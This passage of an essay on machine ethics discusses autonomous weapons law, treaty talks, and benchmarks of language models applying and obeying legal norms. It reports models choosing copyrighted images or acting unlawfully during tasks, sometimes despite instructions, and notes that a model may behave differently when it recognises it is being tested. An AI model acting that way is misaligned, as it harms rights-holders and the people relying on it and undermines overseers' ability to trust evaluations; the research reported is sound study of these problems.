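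Software can have its own version of this problem. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, partly because its programmed criteria were too general. Nobody on the ground had imagined a missile out of anger or fear.

### The record of human soldiers

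Arkin does not claim that robots would be perfect. His main reply to critics is that they would need only to do better than human soldiers, whose record is poor. He relies on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq:

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
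| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

In addition, 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Those who felt very angry were about twice as likely to have done so. Arkin argues that a robot would feel no anger and could hold fire when unsure of a target because it would not need to protect itself.

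These shocking figures do not show how often soldiers break the rules on attacks. Most of them concern attitudes, and the 10% who admitted to mistreating noncombatants had not necessarily shot at anyone. The figures also cannot be compared with an autonomous weapon's error rate in the same streets, because nobody has measured it. Horowitz noted in 2016 that convincing evidence was hard to gather because such weapons generally did not exist.

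Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, looting, recklessness, ethnic hatred and the belief that terror will bring victory. A robot would presumably have none of these motives, but some of them, such as the belief in terror, belong to the people who give the orders. A robot that refused manifestly unlawful orders would help, provided that they could not remove the rule. Arkin's two-key authorisation would make it harder to change the rule secretly, but a government that wanted a massacre could presumably find two people to authorise the change.

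Both sides cite the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Arkin uses this to show how hard it is to turn people into effective fighters. Sharkey, who acknowledges severe criticism of Marshall's methods, sees it as evidence that people resist killing. If Sharkey is right, replacing soldiers with machines would remove a restraint on killing as well as a source of crimes.

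### Holding fire at protected signs

Sharkey thought the real value of Arkin's work would lie in adding safety constraints to weapons to reduce civilian deaths, without describing machines as humane. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott later developed a proposal along these lines. They distinguish a "maximally just" machine, which would work out what it may and may not attack, from a "minimally just" one, which would only recognise what it must not attack. A human would still choose the target, but the minimal machine would abort or divert the attack if it detected something such as the red cross emblem, a listed protected site or a clear sign of surrender.

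This is roughly the governor's third step on its own. It is much easier than the full procedure because the machine doesn't have to determine who is taking a direct part in hostilities or how many deaths would be excessive. If it misses a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the machine, and if it detects one that isn't there, the army loses an opportunity to attack.

In 2015, an American aircraft fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the US military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list and mistook the building for one that the Taliban had seized. A program that had the list and an accurate position for the target could have stopped the attack without understanding why hospitals are protected.

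The proposal would do little for most civilians, who carry no emblem, or for most houses, which are not on a list. An enemy could also paint red crosses on its ammunition stores, although the law forbids this and a commander with good evidence of misuse could override the machine after following Article 19. Automation bias is another risk, since officers might check targets less carefully. Training and supervision can reduce these problems. The proposal succeeds because it requires much less than compliance with the whole code, and it gives the codes-first argument its strongest support among the military proposals.

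### Newer models and tests

In 2023 Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers set out a formal framework for keeping military devices within the laws of war. They described the legal tests that a hypothetical targeting system would have to apply, and the variables that each test depends on. A model like this helps lawyers and engineers identify exactly what they disagree about. If an attack passes the proportionality test and a lawyer thinks it should not, she can look for the variable that has the wrong value. However, the model does not itself supply the values for military advantage and civilian harm.

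DARPA, the US military's research agency, has taken a different approach with a programme called ASIMOV. In late 2024 it announced contracts with seven organisations to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme aims to produce tests rather than weapons. Such tests could fill a serious gap, since the governor's published demonstrations included only two scenarios. But anyone who writes a test about proportionality has to decide which answers are correct, and experienced commanders may disagree.

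### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports. The phrase did not specify whether the instrument would be legally binding.

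The group finished in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened it. The final text leaves out references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the properties that would let an investigator find out why a machine attacked a hospital. A program like the governor can report which rule blocked an attack, so a treaty that required explanations would have favoured such designs.

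The convention's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by an advocacy group that supports a treaty, describes how the text changed during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

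The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to elaborate an instrument by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and insisted a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

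The existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but the ICRC has called on states to also ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would remove most of the need for machines to determine whether someone is directly participating in hostilities or surrendering. Proportionality would remain a problem, since a machine that attacks only military vehicles can still kill people in a nearby taxi.

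States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties, and both are among the leading developers of AI weapons.

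## Language models that learn norms instead of being programmed

Arkin's team had to turn each norm of war into a condition their program could check. Nobody does this for a language model, which learns norms from enormous amounts of text. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that this text includes court decisions, legislation and legal treatises. Developers then train the model further, partly by scoring its answers against written principles. The trained model can discuss a moral dilemma its developers never thought of, but it can also misapply a rule that a short program would apply correctly.

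This is a difficulty for the codes-first argument, which assumes that machines will follow codes well before they have general moral judgement. Language models seem to reverse that order, but how far this is true depends on what they can do with norms besides discuss them.

### Stating, applying and keeping to a norm

Stating a norm, applying it to the facts, and keeping to it while pursuing a goal are separate abilities for a machine. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, draw a similar distinction and imagine a robot called Rosie looking after a child under three who asks for large scissors to cut up paper. Rosie can state the norm if it can say that small children should not have dangerous objects. It applies the norm if it recognises that these scissors are dangerous for this child. It keeps to the norm if it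 then asks the child's mother about safety scissors and doesn't fetch the large ones, however much the child complains.

A rule-based program applies the rules it stores. If Arkin's governor stores a prohibition and its condition is true, the program blocks the attack. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who said that machines in working order are not just law-abiding but "embodiments of law", which fairly describes the governor. But a language model can recite a rule perfectly and then break it, so researchers have to test separately whether it knows a rule and whether it follows it.

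### What models can say about norms

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make the boldest recent claim about the first ability. They argue that a future AI system could count as a person, in the philosopher John Rawls's political sense, even if it felt nothing. Such a person needs a sense of justice, meaning the capacity to understand fair principles, apply them and act from them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current systems have this capacity, but they think the most advanced language models show "considerable normative competence".

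They give several reasons. The models can explain the major theories of moral and political philosophy well enough to pass a graduate exam. They can pick out what matters morally in a new case, and their answers vary less with the wording than most people's. The models can also follow long documents that do far more than list what is allowed and forbidden.

One of the paper's own footnotes cites some evidence against this claim. In a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, models' moral reasoning rated at least as well as people's when the morally important features of a case were clear, but worse when they were not. This is a serious limitation for using a model on a hospital ward. A written question may state that a competent patient is refusing treatment because she fears the cost, but a nurse has to notice the fear and find out the reason for herself. Kolt and colleagues, including Lazar,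 were also more sceptical earlier the same year, writing that AI systems "cannot yet effectively engage in the necessary complex normative judgments" for reasoning from past cases as judges do.

The claim is therefore plausible for discussing cases that somebody has already described well. It applies less to written codes, which a model has to report accurately and not just intelligently. Afane and Ouyang (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, compared three AI research tools on questions about American statutes. The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who had spent months reviewing the statutes by hand. Two commercial tools, from Westlaw and LexisNexis, scored 58% and 64%, and a research tool called STARA scored 83%. Some errors came from failing to find the right provision, and others from misreading its exceptions.

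However, many of STARA's apparent errors turned out to be provisions that the government lawyers had missed, even though they were careful and had months to do the work. After correcting for these significant omissions, Afane and Ouyang put its accuracy at 92%.

### Applying rules about bankruptcy and tax

Bankruptcy law is a good test of the second ability because much of it is arithmetic. People who go bankrupt in the United States can keep property up to limits that vary by state. Suppose a state lets a woman keep up to $4,000 of value in one vehicle and $1,000 in anything else. She has a car worth $3,000 and a motorcycle worth $4,200. She protects $4,000 if she uses the vehicle allowance on the car and the general allowance on the motorcycle, but $5,000 if she swaps them.

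*OpenExempt* encoded federal rules of this kind and those of five states by hand, then used software to generate cases in English and calculate the answers. It tested 13 language models on these cases, the newest of which was GPT-5. Each model was scored from 0 to 1, losing points both for correct answers it left out and for wrong ones it added. When finding the best overall plan for the debtor, GPT-5 scored 0.93 in basic cases but only 0.40 in advanced ones. The best score for an advanced plan was 0.52, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model scored above 0.63 on any advanced task.

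The state law that applies depends on where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing. The models designed for step-by-step reasoning were almost perfect when she had lived in one place, but their scores dropped sharply when she had lived in four. They could usually ignore irrelevant facts, such as a trip to another state for a boating course, when the question was simple, but the same facts misled them when they had to produce a complete plan. Giving them the correct answers to earlier steps sometimes made their final answers worse.

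According to the codes-first argument, these are the easy norms. The researchers left out subjective terms such as "reasonably necessary" so that every question had one right answer. A conventional program produced the answer key, and it would answer every question correctly if given the same encoded facts. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because they had to extract the facts from prose. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better.

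Results in tax law look stronger. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that tested whether models could tell if a statement about someone's taxes followed from the statute. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 91.79% of the time. That is impressive for a model nobody had programmed with the tax code, but about one wrong answer in twelve would be far too many for a tax office or a prison calculating release dates. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (November 2026) also found that general-purpose models did relatively well on two tests of statute law but could be weaker on tasks that demanded precise legal knowledge.

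### Keeping to a rule during a task

To find out whether models follow a norm, researchers have to give them a task with a different goal. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) had 11 models choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 available pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and every task had a lawful solution. The researchers matched the two halves for content and quality, so a model could tell them apart only by opening a file that contained the copyright notice.

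They also varied the instructions. Some mentioned no law, some asked for respect for copyright, some stressed urgency, and some told the model not to worry about licences. For comparison, 176 people without legal training did equivalent tasks. This table shows how often people and two of the models chose a copyrighted picture for the website:

| | No mention of law | Respect copyright | Urgent | Don't worry about licences |
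|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7% | 0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |

A model that picked at random would choose a copyrighted picture about half the time. Without a reminder, Llama 4 Scout did no better than chance, and Claude did only somewhat better. The reminder made a large difference, which shows that the models could follow the rule. But some models still broke it after being told not to, which hardly any of the people did. The human figures are rough, because only about 15 people were given each of the 12 combinations of task and instruction.

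Hui and colleagues conclude that models often put finishing the task ahead of the law. Their own analysis of 100 violations only partly supports this, because most of the violations look more like carelessness than disobedience. In about 45% of them, the model never opened the file with the copyright notice. In another 25%, it opened the file but then assumed that the user already had a licence or lost track of which pictures were protected. The model recognised the problem and put the user's wishes first in only about 10%.

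When users told them not to worry about licences, the commercial models chose copyrighted pictures less often than when nobody mentioned the law. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may have prompted them to check. The models that anyone can download chose copyrighted pictures more often when told not to worry, and Llama 4 Scout did so well over half the time, which carelessness alone would not explain.

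Reminding a model of the law does not always help. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 600 ordinary requests, in areas such as data protection, discrimination and consumer rights, that they could carry out either legally or illegally under European Union law. The models acted lawfully in between 38.1% and 55.3% of the trials that counted. Adding the text of the relevant law and an instruction to obey it made a negligible difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested this way. This may be because a model has to interpret a regulation before it can follow it, whereas a copyright notice states the answer. One weakness of the test is that it looked only at a model's first response. Another is that in the worst category about 70% of trials did not count because the model never used the necessary tool.

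Even the best of these models often broke the rules. Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest violation rate of the models that Hui and colleagues tested, but it chose a copyrighted picture 27.6% of the time, averaged over all tasks and instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the test by Lichkovski and colleagues, but it acted unlawfully in nearly 45% of the trials that counted. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

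### Law-following AI and legal alignment

Some researchers think that developers should respond by making obedience to law a central aim of training. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes an influential version of this idea, in which advanced AI agents would refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The proposal is based on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee who commits fraud for her boss is still responsible for it, which makes it harder for the boss to profit by getting someone else to break the law. If AI agents had no similar duty, a dishonest company could use them to replace employees who were reluctant to break the law.

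Kolt and colleagues place this proposal in a wider field they call "legal alignment". The field includes designing AI systems to obey the law, borrowing the methods that courts use to interpret unclear rules, and using legal relationships as models for how AI systems should treat people. A financial adviser, for example, has a duty of loyalty to her clients, and developers could design an AI adviser to act as though it had the same duty.

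Their main reason for relying on law is that it is more legitimate than a company's own rules. In a democracy, legislators make laws in public, courts test them in real disputes, and voters can get them changed. Law is also far more detailed than any company's document, with different rules for different roles and methods for settling conflicts between those rules. When a legislature amends a statute, the target for AI systems changes too.

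This is close to the codes-first argument, since it starts with existing written norms. But Kolt and colleagues describe law as a "lower bound" that developers should combine with other approaches. They also acknowledge practical problems. An AI agent may work for a user in one country, run on servers in another and affect people in a third, so somebody has to decide whose law it should follow. Many crimes also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that to software. One solution they discuss is for the system to follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing.

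A harder problem is that Kolt and colleagues rely on laws made by legitimate institutions, and those institutions sometimes make bad laws. An agent that refused only illegal requests would have helped prison doctors write the certificates of fitness for punishment that the United Nations' 1955 rules required.

### The constitutions that companies write

Developers already write norms for their models. The first version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models borrowed from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The version published in January 2026 is much longer and mostly describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone create weapons capable of mass casualties, and leaves most other questions to the model's judgement.

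Anthropic says fixed rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify, and are harder for users to argue a model out of, so it uses them where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Elsewhere it prefers judgement, because rules fail in unforeseen situations. It also worries that a crude rule could teach a model more than was intended. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentioned their feelings, even when this did the person no good, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

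OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on who gives the instructions. It sets up a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's rules rank above those of a business using the model, which rank above the user's requests. Many of the rules are defaults that a business or user can change, but only OpenAI can override the others. The document also requires models to comply with applicable laws, and it too relies on judgement where its rules are unclear.

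Kolt and colleagues object that private companies write these documents with little public input. They also think the documents give too little guidance on vague principles such as fairness, though they acknowledge that newer versions are more detailed. The objection about public input is a good one, but developers have reason not to rely on law alone. A chatbot that flatters a lonely man until he stops seeing his friends may not break any law. Kolt and colleagues treat law as a minimum, so the two sides disagree more about who should write the rules that constrain a model's judgement than about whether models need judgement.

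Anthropic makes judgement the default and keeps strict rules for the cases where errors of judgement would be most dangerous, which is nearly the reverse of what the codes-first argument recommends. That order makes much more sense for a general-purpose assistant, which receives too many kinds of requests for any code to cover, than for software that calculates release dates.

### Letting a model read and a program decide

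Language models are good at reading prose and rule-based programs are good at applying rules, so an obvious solution is to combine them. In the simplest version, a model reads a file and records the facts in a fixed form, and a program applies the rules to them. A hospital could have a model read a psychiatrist's notes and record whether the patient has threatened an identifiable person. The program would then apply the confidentiality rules to determine whom the hospital must warn.

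*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system of this kind for criminal cases. One model acts for the prosecution and another for the defence, and each independently extracts the facts and the statutes that might apply. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements are consistent, then tests both versions against the encoded law. Another model writes up the result. The paper reports that the system did much better than language models alone at choosing statutes, reaching verdicts and setting sentences.

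*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports results for SOLAR, a system that turns a tax statute into a structured set of concepts and rules and then applies them to the case. Models without built-in step-by-step reasoning averaged 76.4% on tax calculations with SOLAR, up from 18.8% without it. The gap between them and reasoning models shrank from 68 percentage points to 5.9. If these averages cover the same models, the reasoning models did not improve and may have done slightly worse. *Reasoners or Translators?* calls SOLAR's scoring lenient and concludes from earlier work that hybrid systems do not clearly beat reasoning models working alone.

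Apart from any gain in accuracy, a hybrid makes mistakes easier to trace. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that models did best on legal questions when they worked through a formal version of the rules themselves, without passing it to a solver. But they often misread the formal version, relied on unstated assumptions, and reached their answers without carrying out the logic. A prisoner given such an explanation could check every line and still not know why the model had given that answer. With a solver, the result follows from the recorded facts and rules, so any mistake must be in one of those.

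Hybrids can still get the facts wrong. In one *OpenExempt* case, a savings account has the debtor's name on it, but the money is a gift to his 14-year-old nephew. If the model records the account as the debtor's, the solver will correctly apply the bankruptcy rules to money he does not own. Hybrids therefore help much more with premise 3 of the codes-first argument (applying the terms) than with premise 4 (establishing the facts).

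A separate program can also help a machine follow a norm. Alcaraz uses one to supervise an agent that learns by trial and error, because it is hard to tell from training alone whether such an agent has learned to favour some norms over others. Developers could similarly supervise a language model that chooses pictures, with a few lines of code that read each copyright notice and block any protected picture before the model uses it. This would have prevented nearly all the violations in Copyright-Bench's standard tests. It would fail if the notice were missing, or if the user had a licence that nobody had recorded.

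### Which norms are still easier

Written codes used to have a clear advantage over moral judgement because they were easier to program, but language models have made this matter much less. A hospital can give a model its confidentiality code in ordinary English, along with a page about treating frightened patients kindly, and the model can make some use of both.

Whether codes are easier to apply than moral judgement now depends on the type of machine. A conventional program is still the better choice for a 15-day limit or a dose, but it can't apply the word "degrading" unless somebody defines it. A language model can give a sensible answer about degrading treatment and then make a mistake about which state's bankruptcy law applies. Language models can therefore be better at moral judgement than at applying codes, the opposite of the codes-first prediction, at least where somebody has already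 described the moral case clearly.

Of the advantages of starting with written codes, ease of checking holds up best for models that learn their norms. Hui and colleagues could score more than 30,000 choices automatically because every picture was either protected or not. Similarly, a prison could use a simple program to check thousands of a model's release dates overnight, but it would still need people to check the model's judgements about whether officers had humiliated someone. Checking is also more important when a machine has learned its norms, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads a rule. Researchers have to infer them from behaviour, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

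## Widening a machine's competence step by step

Premise 5 of the codes-first argument is that once a machine is competent in one code, its designers can widen that competence. For example, a hospital that trusts a program to check doses might next let it handle consent forms, and later sell it to a prison.

### Constraints that grow with abilities

On Powers's incrementalist account, designers add constraints as a machine gains abilities, so nobody has to finish a moral theory first. For example, a hospital robot that only carries laundry needs little more than a rule against bumping into people. If engineers add an arm that can open drawers, the robot needs rules about drugs, and if they add a microphone, it needs rules about what patients say near it. Powers thinks designers can also avoid the broader philosophical questions about computer intelligence and autonomy this way. That seems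 right for the laundry robot, because the hospital can work out what harm the arm could do without deciding whether the robot really thinks.

The account works best when engineers knowingly add abilities one at a time. But abilities can combine to create new ones. A camera or access to the staff rota may be harmless on its own, but a robot with both can identify a nurse it sees crying in the linen room. Lin and colleagues add that people may use a machine in settings its designers did not anticipate, and that engineers cannot always predict how a complex system will respond to new inputs. The designers may then discover a new ability only after it has caused harm.

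Wendell Wallach, who wrote *Moral Machines* with Colin Allen, describes machines as growing in autonomy and ethical sensitivity. According to Yale Scientific, autonomy is what a machine has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity depends on the inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. Autonomy and sensitivity need to grow together, because a robot that can lock the doors of a ward but cannot detect smoke is dangerous.

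When a machine's autonomy and ethical sensitivity are both low, designers can foresee the situations it will meet and program its responses, which Wallach and Allen call "operational morality". As both increase, designers can no longer foresee these situations, and the machine needs "functional morality", the capacity to assess moral considerations for itself. Powers proposes that designers adapt the constraints at every step, whereas Wallach and Allen expect that constraints set in advance will at some point no longer be enough.

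Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that a complicated environment need not be morally complicated. Software that runs a factory may face an enormous number of situations, but if the only moral concern is to stop the machines when a person walks in, one rule covers them all. They argue that ethical reasoning becomes important when ethicists cannot state a fully specific principle and the morally different situations are too open-ended to list in advance. Powers's method should therefore extend a machine's competence much further in a factory than in a hospice.

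In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle compares the process to a child's upbringing. Children learn norms by noticing what people usually do and how strongly others react when somebody does something else, and also from adults who tell them what to do. By school age they know a great many norms, but they would still be lost in a business meeting. Malle thinks robots could learn in both ways, as long as they understand that most rules apply in the context where they learned them and not necessarily elsewhere. An elder-care robot would know how to behave in a senior home but might have little idea how to act in a kindergarten. Malle counts this as an advantage because the robot has fewer norms to learn, though it might have to learn more if it were later moved to a kindergarten.

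### More cases, more rules, more roles

Designers can widen a machine's competence in three ways, and each needs its own evidence.

The least ambitious step is to give the machine more cases under a rule it already applies. A program that works out release dates for people serving one sentence could move on to people serving several. The prison should compare the program's error rate with that of its clerks on the same files, including many unusual ones. Matching the clerks' average error rate may not be enough. Cave and colleagues point out that people have learned to predict and manage one another's mistakes, while machines can fail in cases a person would find easy.

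Even a single rule can be hard to extend if it contains an evaluative term. In an exchange about Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), the particularist Jonathan Dancy argued that what is appropriate in one situation may be inappropriate in a slightly different one, and that no rules seem to determine when. His example was negligence, which competent people can recognise case by case without general criteria. If he is right, a machine that has judged 500 cases of negligence correctly may get the next one wrong because of a detail that none of the 500 contained. With a term like this, the machine needs a good record and also has to show that it defers when a case is unclear.

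Adding more rules within one role is harder because a new rule can conflict with the old ones. Suppose a care robot already reminds residents to take their tablets, and its designers add a rule against waking anyone. The two rules conflict when a resident is asleep at the time her tablet is due, and testing either rule alone would not reveal the problem. The designers should rerun the old tests with the new rule in place, then test all the rules together on cases the designers have not seen, preferably written by night staff.

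Adding roles is the hardest step, because the same fact can call for different conduct in different roles. A nurse who learns that a patient uses illegal drugs should normally keep it to herself, but a prison officer who learns the same about a prisoner may have to report it. The machine has to know whose code it is working under before it can apply any rule. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* notes that one ethical framework may dominate within a field, such as the principles of biomedical ethics in medicine or cost-benefit analysis in finance, but warns that balancing several frameworks in one machine would add considerable complexity.

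A good record in a hospital shows that a machine can read files and do arithmetic, but it is almost no evidence that the machine will treat prisoners properly, so the prison should test it as if it were new. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will ever have full moral competence but thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where moral sensitivity plays a smaller role. Those domains probably include working out release dates but not most of palliative care.

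### A worked example of deferral

Suppose a hospital office makes 1,000 decisions a month about who may see patients' records. The figures in this example are invented. In 800 cases the rule clearly settles the answer, and a machine gets 0.1% of them wrong. The other 200 cases are hard, so the machine passes them to staff, who get 3% wrong. The expected number of errors is:

800 × 0.001 + 200 × 0.03 = 0.8 + 6 = 6.8

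If staff with that 3% error rate decided everything, they would make 30 errors. But suppose the machine mistakes 10 of the hard cases for clear ones and gets half of them wrong. The table shows the effect, along with what happens if it mistakes 50:

| | Machine's errors on clear cases | Machine's errors on hard cases | Staff's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | – | – | 30 | 30 |
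| Machine defers all 200 hard cases | 0.8 | 0 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Machine keeps 10 hard cases by mistake | 0.8 | 5 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Machine keeps 50 hard cases by mistake | 0.8 | 25 | 4.5 | 30.3 |

Ten misplaced cases, 1% of the total, add 4.7 errors. Applying the rule badly would add as many only if the machine's error rate on clear cases rose almost sevenfold, from 0.1% to 0.69%. Even perfect accuracy on the clear cases would prevent less than one error a month. The designers should therefore put most of their effort into getting the machine to recognise where the rule stops applying.

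This is also difficult. Lin and colleagues list it among what may be the biggest challenges for rule-based robots. They ask how a robot ordered not to let humans come to harm would know that a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier is not about to hurt him.

The comparison with 30 errors overstates the machine's advantage, because it assumes that staff get clear cases wrong as often as hard ones. If staff get only 1% of the clear cases wrong, they make 14 errors when they decide every case, and the machine loses its advantage once it keeps 16 hard cases by mistake. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although sending a woman's address to her violent ex-husband is far worse than making an insurer wait a week.

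A machine can reduce the risk by deferring to staff more often. With the original figures, staff have a 3% chance of error on any case, while the machine has a 0.1% chance on a clear case and 50% on a hard one. It should therefore defer whenever the chance that a case is hard exceeds about 6%. This works only if the machine can estimate that chance, which it is least likely to do in cases of open texture.

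### Granting permission and taking it back

The machine did not flag the 10 misplaced cases, so staff would have to look for them by rechecking a random sample of the 810 cases it treated as clear. A sample of 81 would contain one of the 10 on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none. The hospital should therefore keep sampling for many months before it gives the machine anything new to decide.

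Lin and colleagues quote a US Department of Defense document that recommends a patient "crawl-walk-run" approach to armed robots, in which each application has to be shown to be reliable. Hospitals and prisons could do the same by granting permission for one type of case at a time, which would let them withdraw it for that type without switching off the whole system. They would be wise to decide in advance what error rate will trigger a withdrawal, because people find it much harder to give up a machine once they depend on it. Hospitals and prisons also need enough trained staff to take over, as Washington's corrections department did when it had to calculate release dates by hand.

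A machine can also gain authority that nobody meant to give it. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* describes how this could happen with programs that only advise. A doctor who overrules the program knows that a lawyer could later find its advice in the computer's records, so she may start to follow it even when she disagrees. The hospital could watch for this by recording how often doctors depart from the advice. A fall to nearly zero would mean either that the program had become excellent or that doctors had stopped making their own decisions.

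### Whether first steps lead to the goal

The best-known objection to step-by-step progress in AI comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed. He took the idea from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had accused AI researchers of a "first step fallacy" decades earlier. A machine that can count a prisoner's days in solitary confinement may be closer to moral judgement only in the way that a man who climbs a hill is closer to the sky, which he will not reach by walking further.

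However, *A History of First Step Fallacies* describes a mistake about prediction. A hospital that tests each new permission before granting it does not have to predict where the process will end. Allen made a similar reply to Dancy in 2011, saying that he did not have an "all-or-nothing view" of what people should want from machines and would need a much more detailed case about the risks before he gave up on something more limited.

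This reply holds for adding cases and rules, where each step is useful by itself. It does not support the hope that a machine will reach general moral judgement by mastering one code after another. Language models can discuss moral questions that no code covers, but their developers did not achieve this by extending a program that applied a hospital's rules. On this point, the history since 2012 supports Dreyfus, although it also shows that machines can gain broader competence in another way.

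Dancy himself suggested such a route. He thought that connectionist machines, which learn by adjusting the connections in a network, might learn from previous cases much as children do. Engineers might then copy the resulting competence from one machine to another, whereas each person has to learn individually. Copying would make it easy to extend a machine's work from one hospital to 100, but it would also copy any flaw.

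### Staff who lose the skill

The worked example depends on staff who are good at hard cases. Cave and colleagues doubt that staff will keep this skill, and apply the writer Tim Harford's account of the "automation paradox" to moral decisions. Automatic systems hide incompetence by correcting people's mistakes, and they erode competent people's skills by giving them less practice. Because these systems tend to fail in unusual or complex situations, people have to step in when the task is hardest. Harford's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall.

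In the worked example, staff who decide every case make 14 errors if they get 1% of the clear cases and 3% of the hard ones wrong. If the machine takes the clear cases and staff then get 6.6% of the hard ones wrong, the total is again 14. The benefit therefore disappears if staff become slightly more than twice as likely to get hard cases wrong, even if the machine recognises every hard case.

Cave and colleagues offer an argument and an analogy with flying, but no measurements of how moral judgement declines. The staff in the example still get a lot of practice, deciding 200 hard cases a month. New staff are a bigger worry, because people usually learn a job on its easy cases, and the machine now handles those. Each widening also removes the easiest of the cases that remain. Airlines deal with a similar problem by making pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. A hospital could give trainees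 a share of the clear cases and compare their answers with the machine's. This would use some of the time the machine saves, so managers will be tempted to cut this training.

### Standards rewritten for machines

An institution can also make a machine look competent by changing what counts as a right answer. Suppose a care home has a duty to treat residents with dignity. No machine can check that, so the managers replace the duty with a rule that staff must answer every call bell within five minutes, which the machine can monitor perfectly. If a carer arrives in two minutes and shouts at a resident, that resident no longer appears in the figures as badly treated.

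The same thing could happen in the records office. If the hospital rewrote its rules so that all 1,000 cases counted as clear, the machine's 0.1% error rate would produce one recorded error a month. That looks better than 6.8, but the 200 hard cases would be as hard as before for the patients. Error rates therefore cannot justify widening a machine's work if the institution has changed the standard to suit the machine.

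Some rewriting improves a norm. The 15-day limit on solitary confinement, for example, adds to the ban on degrading treatment without replacing it. A care home could likewise keep its duty of dignity, use the five-minute rule as a minimum, and have inspectors talk to residents.

The risk grows when many institutions buy the same software. Cave and colleagues worry about "value imperialism", in which a widely used algorithm spreads the values of one group, such as its programmers, perhaps unintentionally. If one company's programmers choose five minutes, that figure could become the standard in thousands of homes where nobody had discussed it. Cave and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which people delegate so many moral decisions that they no longer know what it would mean for the machines to fail, and staff who had forgotten why they used to write about dignity would be partway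 there.

### Turning ethical machinery to other uses

The machinery that lets a robot help people can also let it harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrates this with two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a person choosing between two buttons, and the other was her assistant. Only the assistant knew which button brought a reward and which a penalty.

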